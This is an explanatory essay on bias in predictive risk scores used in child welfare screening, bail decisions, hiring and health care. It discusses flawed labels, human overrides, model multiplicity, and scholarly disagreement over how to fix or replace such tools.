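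Making overrides easier would risk widening the racial gap, because the largest reduction in that gap came from the default that made overrides harder. The default makes overriding equally hard for a biased screener and a well-informed one. Albright likewise finds, in a 2026 working paper cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, that a recommendation can affect decisions differently from a prediction alone.

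People may also use their authority to override scores mainly to defend what they already think. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored middling ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and included too little context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match it. Those criticisms may well be correct, but a caseworker could make them about any score, including an accurate one.

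#### Feedback on results

Allegheny County's screeners seldom learn what happened to the families they assessed unless a child died or nearly died. They can't tell which of their overrides were mistakes, and they would learn to investigate more from the cases they do hear about. The county already has some of the data for better feedback. It could tell screeners how often a court later removed a child after they overrode a low or high score, as Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated for the whole office. Decisions about families nobody investigated would still be hard to judge, since harm in those homes may never be recorded.

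### Outside scrutiny

The Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the tool in 2022. According to AP's *potential bias in child welfare algorithm*, its reporters found that influential child-welfare tools flagged whether parents had disabilities, and their work led the US Justice Department to open a civil rights investigation. In a report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023), a family lawyer described filing a complaint with the department for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

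The county said AP's article on racial disparities contained several inaccuracies, and it published the Carnegie Mellon researchers' response to AP's account of their work. The Justice Department does not appear to have announced any findings by December 2026.

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and that California abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Allegheny County was still using its tool in October 2026 and had advised other places that were considering one. The published studies of the tool's effects mostly end in 2019, so they provide little evidence of how screeners use it today.

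## How the pursuit of efficiency keeps biased models in use

Allegheny County adopted its score because staff were making inconsistent decisions from the same records. Judges who set bail are inconsistent too, and research on them provides the strongest evidence that a model can improve on human decisions.

### What a good model could gain

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated what would happen if New York City's courts followed a model's predictions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and courts could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

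Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the model's choices with the judges'. They relied partly on differences between judges. The release rate of the most lenient fifth of judges was nearly 25 percentage points higher than that of the strictest fifth, although which judge a defendant saw was largely a matter of chance.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them miss their court dates. A strict judge with similar cases releases 800, and 90 miss theirs. The researchers have the model pick the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would have left 800 people free and 75 missed dates, 15 fewer than under the strict judge. All these outcomes are known because the lenient judge released all 900 people. But there is no record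 of how defendants jailed even by lenient judges would have behaved if released, so a simulation that releases some of them needs further assumptions.

The model also had a better label than most because it predicted missed court dates, which courts record directly and New York law made the focus of bail decisions. The estimates for other crimes still depended on arrests.

A model doesn't have to be very good to outperform unaided judges. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after unexpected losses by a state university's football team. Another study attributed about two thirds of the difference in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination. Letting judges override a model doesn't reliably improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human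 Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, warn that gains like these are easy to lose. A developer may predict only one of the things a decision should depend on, a mistake they call "omitted payoff bias". For instance, a prediction of reoffending covers much of what a judge must consider at a bail hearing, but at sentencing it leaves out remorse and blame. Developers may also ignore outcomes missing from their data or misjudge how staff will respond to a score. Buyers often can't detect these faults, and in 2021 a risk score, unlike a new medicine, could be sold without being tested in trials.

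The two economists helped build a tool that New York City introduced in November 2019. The old tool had recommended release for 41% of white defendants and 32% of Black defendants. The new one recommended it for about 84% of both groups, and its scores were calibrated by race. Despite the equal recommendations, judges' decisions produced a three-point gap in favour of white defendants. Better prediction explains only part of the improvement, because the city also chose a much more lenient threshold. The old tool showed signs of poor calibration by race, yet the city had used it since 2003.

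### Cheap records and narrow goals

An institution that wants a score to save money has a reason to build it from records it already holds, such as a hospital's bills, a police force's arrests or an employer's past hiring decisions. A better label may require new data and a long wait. Wang and colleagues point out that a lender studying how its decisions affect repayment may have to wait years for borrowers to repay or default. The answer may also apply only to that lender's customers, so a software company can't sell it to everyone.

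Convenience also affects what an institution tries to achieve. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that agencies often use predictions of crime to decide who gets a place on a social programme, although the people most likely to offend may not be those it would help most. Wang and colleagues add that a risk score fits a policy of locking people up better than one of rehabilitating them. A court that buys a model to predict who will miss a hearing may never consider helping defendants attend.

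Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that officials usually work out their goals while comparing specific policies, whereas someone must choose a model's goal before it can be built. Software developers sometimes make that choice, and they may pick whichever goal is easiest to program. In organ transplants, he says, the move to algorithms prioritized the total benefit from the available organs over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

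### When a repair looks like a loss

Developers usually compare models by how well they predict the recorded label. If the label is biased, this comparison can favour the more biased model.

Consider again the two groups of 1,000 people, each with 200 offenders, where police detect half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. Suppose that half of each group is under 30, and that these younger people include 120 of the group's 200 offenders. A model fitted to the records will give these risks:

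| | Under 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 12% | 8% |
| Second group | 6% | 4% |

If the police can flag 1,000 people, this model will choose everyone in the first group. A repaired model that ignores group membership will choose everyone under 30. The two models compare as follows:

| | Model fitted to the records | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offenders flagged | 100 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
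| Actual offenders flagged | 200 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| AUC, measured on the records | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| AUC, measured on actual offending | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The repaired model flags 40 more offenders, but the records show it flagging 10 fewer, so a manager who has only the records will probably reject it.

The manager could also be right. If the second group really offended half as often, the repair would make predictions worse. The unrepaired model would score better on a test that uses the records, whether or not the manager is right.

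In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the outcome used to measure accuracy may be the wrong one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai later applied this argument to COMPAS. The argument is a good answer to the claim that making a model fairer must reduce its accuracy, but it can't show that a particular repair won't.

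Cofone also argues that some definitions of fairness, such as the requirement that groups have equal error rates, can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy. This is less convincing, because a court that flagged defendants by tossing a coin would meet that requirement, with error rates of 50% in every group.

Correcting for bias has sometimes reduced overall accuracy only slightly, even when accuracy is measured against the existing labels, as with the calibration penalty proposed for PATTERN and the constraint on error rates in the COMPAS experiment.

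### Many models with the same accuracy

Even when the label is sound, a fairer model need not be less accurate. Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. This happens because many inputs contain overlapping information, so different combinations of them can predict about equally well.

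For example, an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 in each group would do the job well. One model relies on a written test and the other on a sample of work:

| | Written test | Work sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected (good workers among them) | 60 (40) | 50 (35) |
| Women selected (good workers among them) | 40 (30) | 50 (35) |
| Good workers among all those selected | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
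| Correct decisions about all applicants | 70% | 70% |

The employer loses nothing by choosing the second model, but a developer who stops after building the first will never know it exists.

Cofone cites *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), in which Emily Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. This would shift the work from rejected applicants, who rarely have the data, to the companies, which are best able to do it.

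The search is less useful when all the candidate models are trained on the same biased label. In the police example, the best AUC on the records is 0.62. A developer who considers only models within 0.02 of the best would reject the repaired model, whose AUC is 0.55, as too inaccurate. At best, the developer might find a model with a slightly smaller gap between the groups.

A developer who compares hundreds of models may also pick one that looks fair only by chance in the test data. Testing the chosen model on new cases reduces this risk, though Amsterdam's pilot showed that a balance achieved on old cases may not last.

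Ludwig and Mullainathan also suggest changing the data the model learns from. Developers could train it on serious offences, where police have less discretion, or on convictions instead of arrests. They could also include each person's race in the data. If half of all arrests of minority residents were false and no arrests of white residents were, the model could then learn to give less weight to a minority resident's earlier arrests.

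This works if the label is reliable, as with missed court dates. If the label is a later arrest, the same false arrests affect it, and the model may use race to raise minority residents' scores.

### What an institution loses when it automates

Much of the saving from a score comes from using less staff time. But replacing the staff's work also removes a source of evidence about whether the score works. Amsterdam couldn't compare its model with its caseworkers during the pilot because the model had taken over their initial screening.

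Consistency can remove evidence too. The bail study was possible because judges disagreed. If every judge had followed the same score and threshold, nobody would have released the defendants rated too risky, and researchers could not have learned how many of them would have come to court. An institution can preserve this evidence by deciding some cases another way, but it then gives up part of the saving and has to deliberately treat similar people differently.

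Appeals also use up the time a score saves. Wang and colleagues argue that a person can challenge a decision properly only if the institution explains it, shows them the data it used and has someone review the case. They found that none of the eight systems they examined seemed to meet these conditions well enough.

Appeals can take up much or all of the time that a predictive score saves. Suppose a score saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, or about 1,670 hours. If 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes two hours, the appeals take 1,000 hours. If 10% appeal, they take 2,000 hours, which is more than the score saved.

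An institution that doesn't pay staff to oversee automated decisions may not discover its mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the government eventually resigned. Narayanan writes that vendors commonly advertise full automation but, when errors appear, point to contract terms that require a person to make the final decision. The institution then formally has human oversight but hasn't paid for staff to carry it out.

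A score can also protect the people who use it from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%. The results fit the idea that judges have less to fear from a released defendant's violent crime if an algorithm recommended the release. This protection may also give officials a reason to keep a score they doubt, though that is an inference from the study, not a finding.

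The pursuit of efficiency can also end a tool's use. Many police departments dropped PredPol because it cost too much or gave officers little information. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after researchers and reporters showed how badly it performed. Both products failed at something their buyers cared about. Optum's score predicted costs well, so a hospital that wanted to control costs had no similar reason to give it up.

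### One score in many places

Employers and courts make different mistakes, so someone treated unfairly by one may do better with another. A shared score can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Ludwig and Mullainathan reported in 2021 that more than 66 million people lived in places that used the Public Safety Assessment. According to Wang and colleagues, courts across the country also use a tool developed from a small sample of defendants in Ohio.

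Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than one qualified woman in 100,000 will be rejected by all ten, and even fewer men. If all ten use the same model, inputs and threshold, they will all reject the same people, so 30% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men will get no offer from any of them.

An audit of any single employer would give the same figures in both cases. Narayanan argues more generally that fairness measures usually cover only one decision system and so miss harm that builds up across several.

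Real employers fall between these extremes. Human recruiters share some prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. Employers that use the same software can configure it differently. The dispute over Workday is partly about how much its customers' systems have in common.

When many institutions share a model, a single repair can help all of them. If Optum adopted the less biased label it tested, patients at many hospitals could benefit. But a hospital has to wait for the vendor to make the change, and a repair that suits one place may not suit another. In Kentucky, the Public Safety Assessment is miscalibrated by race, and the error favours white defendants at some scores and Black defendants at others. Ludwig and Mullainathan think each jurisdiction should be able to adjust a tool to its own view of fairness, but the most widely used tools were not designed to allow this.

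### Disagreement over what to change

#### An unequal past

In the law article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson argues that the main problem is prediction itself. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for Black people, whether a judge or a model makes it.

Mayson rejects the usual remedies. She argues that removing inputs linked to race or forcing equal results across groups makes the forecast less accurate without changing the conditions behind it, and that returning to judges' intuition would probably produce at least as much inequality and make it harder to see. She acknowledges that the evidence for algorithms' greater accuracy isn't conclusive and that algorithms can become entrenched because changing them takes money and special skills.

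She proposes changing how courts respond to risk. If the available records don't fairly represent serious crime, courts shouldn't restrict anyone's liberty because of a prediction based on them. Where the records are good enough, the usual response to high risk should be support, such as help with housing, work or medical treatment. Courts would detain only people who pose an acute threat, so wrongly flagging someone as high risk would do much less harm.

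Using a score to offer support makes a biased label less dangerous but doesn't remove the bias. Optum's score was also used to offer support, and Black patients missed out on it because their scores were too low. Mayson concedes that there is little evidence on which measures reduce an individual's risk of committing a crime. She also notes that some police programmes were meant to combine help with threats of punishment, but the help tended to disappear in practice.

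#### The burden of proof

Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a predictive system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures, and chose eight with serious consequences. They checked each system against seven objections, including poor labels, limited accuracy and a lack of appeals. They found concrete or partial evidence that every objection applied to every system, though much of it was indirect or came from similar systems.

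They also argue that redesign can't remove these problems. For labels, that is only partly true. Optum's replacement label was still a proxy, but it removed most of the measured bias.

One alternative that Wang and colleagues suggest is a partial lottery, in which an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the people who meet it. This suits university places or research grants when nobody can predict success accurately. It would also prevent one model's mistake from excluding the same qualified person everywhere. They accept that a lottery might be unsuitable for bail, where people with similar cases have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

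#### Fairness as too narrow a goal

Narayanan thinks researchers and campaigners have focused too much on differences between groups. A hiring test that scored applicants at random would treat every group equally and could pass a bias audit, but it would still reject good applicants for no reason. He cites reporters who found that one video-interview tool scored a candidate much higher when the reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Companies that sell such tools publicise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance.

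Kleinberg and colleagues compared ways of deciding which defendants to jail while they await trial, but did not settle how much crime jailing someone must prevent to be justified. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Other methods might give different answers, but a court can't sensibly choose a risk threshold without some view of how the harm of jail compares with the harm of crime.

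Narayanan also questions the assumption that an institution has a fixed number of places to fill. Money spent on a better model could pay for more places instead. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than selecting people more accurately.

Measures of group differences are still useful despite Narayanan's criticism. Comparing Black and white patients' health revealed that Optum's score had the wrong label. Narayanan also regards such measures as useful warnings, and he accepts that it is hard to test whether work on fairness delays deeper reform.

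#### Testing what happens to people

Liu and colleagues propose judging a system by how it changes decisions and people's lives rather than by how well it predicts. Suppose one student has a 60% chance of leaving university because she plans to start a company, and advice would lower it only to 58%. Another has a 40% chance because he is struggling with his courses, and advice would lower it to 20%. A model that predicts who will leave ranks the first student higher, although advice would reduce the second student's risk by ten times as much.

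Researchers have tested few systems in this way, and the results are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. This is encouraging, but the trial tested the advice and the data together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of a system that warns Wisconsin schools about students who may drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

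Testing a system's effects doesn't avoid the problem of labels. A police force that ran a perfect randomised trial but measured success by arrests could still conclude that sending more patrols to an over-policed area had worked.

Narayanan was also an author of the papers by Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, so these three criticisms aren't fully independent.

#### Keeping the tools and improving them

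Ludwig and Mullainathan blame most failures on how people build, buy and regulate models, all of which people can change. They think biased models are easier to correct than biased officials. About two decades ago, experiments exposed racial bias in how employers read résumés, and little has changed since, whereas someone with access to a model can test it on thousands of cases and adjust it.

Finding and fixing bias depends on access to the model and its test results, and on the motives of the people in charge. Both were favorable for New York's bail tool, because university researchers helped build it and the city wanted to release more people. A company has less reason to look for bias or fix it if its customers mainly want to save time and it can keep its model and test results private.

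Both sides would therefore require better evidence before an institution uses a score. Wang and colleagues expect most scores to fail that requirement, while Ludwig and Mullainathan believe careful developers could build many that meet it.
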